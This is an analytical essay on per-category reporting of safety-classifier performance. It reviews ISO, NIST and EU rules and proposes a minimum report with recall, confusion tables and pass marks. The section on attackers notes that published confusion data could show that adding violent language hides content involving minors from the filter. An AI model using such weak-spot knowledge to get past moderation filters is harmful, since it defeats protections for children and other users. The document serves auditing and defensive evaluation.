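Existing rules mostly let developers decide which scores to publish. The international standard on classifiers requires a reason for the chosen average but not a score for each category. EU law requires error figures for automated moderation, but breaks them down by language instead of by kind of harm. A report of about a page would expose most of the failures described so far if it gave counts, recall and precision for every category, along with pass marks fixed in advance. Its most detailed parts could help people evade a filter, so those parts are better shown to auditors than to the public.

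### The international standard

ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 is a technical specification for measuring how well classifiers work. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023). Testers who follow it must justify their choice of a micro, macro or weighted average, and their choice of score in multi-label tests. They must also account for the number and distribution of test samples when making claims about performance.

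In the running example, a developer could meet these requirements by reporting a micro-F1 of 0.933, explaining that it counts every label once, and listing the number of positives in each category (800, 180 and 20). Readers would learn that sexual content involving minors is rare in the test, but not that the classifier misses 80% of it.

A separate list covers what testers should report but aren't required to. It includes the numbers of correct and incorrect classifications at representative thresholds, but doesn't specify a breakdown by category. Confidence intervals aren't on the list. Testers should run significance tests or state that they ran none.

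Severity comes in only as an option. The standard describes Fβ, a version of F1 in which β sets how much more recall matters than precision:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A rule requiring F2 (β = 2) for severe categories would distinguish the two classifiers, which both have an F1 of 0.32. The one that finds 4 of the 20 messages about minors has an F2 of 0.24, and the one that finds all 20 with 85 false alarms has an F2 of 0.54.

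The standard even contains an example of a hidden weak class. A classifier sorts 4,964 items into classes A, B and C, with these results:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| F1 for class A | 80.0% |
| F1 for class B | 91.9% |
| F1 for class C | 19.8% |
| Micro-F1 | 85.9% |
| Weighted F1 | 87.6% |
| Macro-F1 | 63.9% |

The classifier correctly labels 65 of the 223 items in class C and puts 144 of the rest in class B. The example includes a full table of these confusions, but a developer could omit that table and all three class scores and still comply.

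Exact match is risky for moderation, although the standard suggests it can suit a first assessment of highly imbalanced data. In the running example, the exact match score stays above 98% even if the classifier misses every message about minors.

In May 2026, ISO/IEC registered a draft, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), which will replace the 2022 text. Requiring the class scores and the confusion table in the new version would be a small change, since the example in the 2022 text already shows how to produce both.

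### Guidance from NIST and other evaluators

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, voluntary guidance from the American standards institute NIST, says accuracy measurements "may include disaggregation of results for different data segments", so a breakdown by category is optional. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* summarizes the framework's suggested actions, which include documenting how testers chose their metrics and which ones they considered but didn't use. A developer following that suggestion who calculated a macro-F1 of 0.723 but published only the micro-F1 of 0.933 would have to disclose that macro-F1 was considered, though not necessarily its value.

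In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft on automated tests of language models, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft recommends that testers consider publishing the result for each test item as well as overall statistics, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). This could be the most useful idea in any of the rules, because readers can calculate any average, and each category's recall that the average hides, if the published results include each item's true categories and the classifier's flags.

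The Princeton researchers argue that NIST should go further and have testers also report the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity, because a mean and its standard error can hide how severe the failures are. In their own tests of AI agents on customer service tasks, they checked full records of the agents' actions against a list of rules. They found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which they couldn't have learned from the final accuracy scores.

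In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen civil society groups ask for results by protected class, such as race or disability, for AI used in areas such as housing and employment. These results could show that a moderation system wrongly flags one group's posts more often, but not that it misses one kind of harm. The groups also ask NIST to recommend what testers should do when a test finds harm, since publishing a weakness doesn't oblige anyone to fix it.

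The clearest general rule is that evaluators should identify the sub-components of what they are testing and measure them separately. It comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. For a guard model, the rule would mean a score for each harm category. But the document mainly covers capability tests and excludes safeguard testing, refusal tests and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't apply to most of the tests that matter here.

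NIST's newest draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is even looser. It helps each organization design an assessment around its own goals. This flexibility makes sense for a method meant to cover every kind of AI, but two companies that used it could publish results with no figure in common.

### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how many pieces of content they acted on, broken down by type of violation and detection method. They must also report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms have to break those indicators down by official EU language. The Act doesn't require platforms to break the indicators down by harm category, weight them by severity, or report confidence intervals or the counts behind them.

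A reader can therefore learn how many posts a platform removed automatically for hate, but not how much hate the system missed. The term "error rate" adds to the problem, because a rate based on users' successful appeals of removals can include only false alarms. In the running example, such a rate would show at most one error in the category for minors and omit the 16 misses.

Laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, target different harms. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for new models, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer can comply without publishing recall figures for hate or self-harm. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Auditors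 checking whether a developer follows its own framework would check recall by category only if the framework set a minimum.

### Model cards and medical imaging

Two research proposals come closer to what is needed. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposes a short document to accompany each released model. The document gives the decision threshold, explains how the developer estimated uncertainty, and breaks results down by relevant factors, such as age or skin type. The paper's examples concern groups of people, but a developer could add harm category as a factor without changing the format.

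*Metrics reloaded*, the recommendations for image analysis, deals with severity more directly. Before choosing scores, researchers describe their problem, including whether some classes matter more than others and whether some confusions are worse. For a safety classifier, this would include the difference between missing an insult and missing the abuse of a child. Both proposals are voluntary, so a developer can still publish only an average.

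### A minimum report for the standing example

The report below combines the useful parts of these rules. It uses the earlier case in which 12 of the 20 messages about minors are also violent. The classifier finds none of those 12 and 4 of the other 8. No other message has two labels. All three categories use the threshold that maximizes micro-F1.

| | Hate | Violence | Sexual content involving minors |
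|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Attacks on people for a protected trait | Threats or praise of physical harm | Sexual content that includes anyone under 18 |
| Positives | 800 | 180 | 20 |
| Threshold | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 0.95 (0.93 to 0.96) | 0.90 (0.85 to 0.94) | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.42) |
| Precision (95% interval) | 0.95 (0.93 to 0.96) | 0.90 (0.85 to 0.94) | 0.80 (0.38 to 0.96) |
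| Recall, label alone | 760 of 800 | 152 of 168 | 4 of 8 |
| Recall, with another label | No such messages | 10 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Pass mark: recall the test must support | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Result | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The developer sets the pass marks before running the test. Aviation safety engineers already work this way. The Princeton University researchers point out that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets that depend on the consequences of a failure.

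With only 20 positives, even a perfect classifier would miss the pass mark for the minors category, so the developer needs more positives before any classifier can pass.

The second part of the report shows what happened to the messages that the classifier missed:

| Missed messages | Flagged as hate | Flagged as violence | Flagged as involving minors | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate (40) | – | 6 | 0 | 34 |
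| Violence (18) | 5 | – | 1 | 12 |
| Sexual content involving minors (16) | 4 | 10 | – | 2 |

Most missed hate gets no flag, while most missed messages about minors get the wrong flag or only one of two correct flags.

Readers can adapt these counts to their own traffic using a method Opitz describes, which multiplies the counts for each true class by how much more common that class is in their traffic. On a platform with ten times as many messages about minors, and otherwise the same traffic, about 100 of those messages would be flagged only as violence.

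The report also gives the formula behind any overall score. Two formulas are called macro-F1, so the entry here would be "macro-F1, the mean of the three categories' F1 scores: 0.723". Weighted F1 also needs a warning, because Opitz shows that it doesn't always rise with more correct predictions. Adding a correctly classified item from a weak class can lower the score by giving that class more weight.

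### When the categories change

The last item is a crosswalk, which links old categories to new ones whenever a developer merges, splits or renames them. Suppose the next version of the taxonomy merges violence and sexual content involving minors into "severe harm". The merged category has 188 messages, and the same classifier flags 167 of them under one of the two old labels. Recall is now 0.89, and the 0.20 no longer appears, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

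To prevent this, the developer would score the new classifier under both the old and the new categories for at least one release. This would have helped when OpenAI merged its hate and harassment tests. OpenAI already provided a simple crosswalk when it renamed "violence" to "gore", by noting that the test stayed the same.

Changes to the test procedure need the same treatment. OpenAI published forecasts of how often GPT-5.5 would produce prohibited content, but then changed its simulation method so much that it couldn't fairly check the forecasts against real use. Running the old method alongside the new one might have made the comparison possible.

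### What each item exposes

| Item | Failure it exposes | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A taxonomy with no separate category for a severe harm | Labellers who misapply the definition |
| Positives and intervals | Scores based on a few messages, or on none | Positives that are near copies of one another |
| Recall and precision at the threshold in use | Averages that hide a category, and thresholds tuned for common ones | Weak spots within a category |
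| Confusion table | Credit for a wrong or merely related label | Mistakes shared by the classifier and the labellers |
| Recall with the label alone | Common labels that hide rare ones | Rare harms missing from the test |
| Averaging formula | Two scores with the same name | Any weak category, if it appears without the rows above |
| Crosswalk | Merged or renamed categories | Easier test messages under an unchanged name |
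| Pass marks | Standards adjusted after the results | Pass marks set too low |

The labels are the biggest remaining weakness, because every figure in the report depends on them. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated grading against human judgments on a representative sample, so the report should state how many positives people checked in each category.

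Recall also doesn't show whether a classifier misses the same messages every time. This matters for guard models that write out their answers, because those answers can vary between runs. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times to tell consistent failures from random ones. If a guard always misses the same 16 messages, a developer can study and correct those failures more easily than misses that change with every run.

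### Would publishing weak spots help attackers?

Anyone who wants to share sexual content about minors can learn from a published recall of 0.20 that the filter misses four in five such messages. The row for messages with two labels is riskier to publish, because readers could infer from it that adding violent language keeps the minors flag from appearing.

A published figure helps attackers less when anyone can download the guard model, since they can test it in private. On a closed platform, each attempt to probe the filter can lead to a ban or a report to the authorities, so a published figure gives attackers information they couldn't safely collect themselves.

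The best reply is to give auditors more than the public. An auditor could receive the whole report, including the confusion table and the thresholds. The public version could contain the definitions, the counts and whether each category passed. The developer could add recall for a failed severe category after fixing the problem or after a set delay. Without a deadline, the developer could withhold a bad result indefinitely.

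OpenAI publishes a score for each of its moderation model's thirteen categories, including sexual content involving minors, so it evidently considers the risk of helping attackers acceptable for that kind of score. But those scores summarize performance across all thresholds, so they are less useful to an attacker than recall at the threshold in use.

### Small counts and unlawful test material

Readers can easily misinterpret a recall based on 20 messages, but leaving out the category would mislead them more. Printing "4 of 20" with its interval makes the uncertainty obvious. If a category has very few positives, the report can include "not enough data" next to the count, so readers at least know that nobody has shown the classifier works there.

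Comparing many categories also produces false alarms, as with OpenAI's forecasts, so the report should state how many comparisons the developer made.

Some test material may be illegal to hold, since possessing sexual images of children is a crime in many countries. Laws on text vary, and a developer may not want to store or share sexual text about children even where it is legal. This limits who can run the test, but it doesn't prevent anyone from publishing the counts. An organization with legal authority to hold the material could run the classifier and return only the completed table.

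The same approach works for item-level results. Each row can list a message's number, its true labels and the classifier's flags, but not its text. That is enough to recalculate every score in the minimum report. Keeping the messages private also helps keep them out of future training data, where they would inflate later scores.

### Would anyone read it, and would it change anything?

OpenAI's moderation model has thirteen categories, so a table with nine rows for each would have 117 cells. Few buyers will read all of it, but the summary can show the most important result, the worst one, next to the overall score: "Micro-F1 0.933. Failed: sexual content involving minors, recall 0.20 (4 of 20)." A developer would have to print this line wherever it quotes the overall score, because many people see only the announcement.

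The best evidence that such breakdowns change companies' behaviour comes from face analysis. A 2018 audit, *Gender Shades*, tested how well systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ identified people's gender, and published separate error rates by sex and skin type. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three companies had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower than before.

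The follow-up also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. Their overall error rates were 8.7% and 6.6%, but their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% and 22.5%. By the same date, the three companies whose weak group had been made public had either improved much more than these two or started from a better position. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, and the three companies may have partly tuned their systems to the set of faces, which was the same in both audits. The pressure came from outside researchers and the press, so a table a developer publishes about its own classifier might have less effect.
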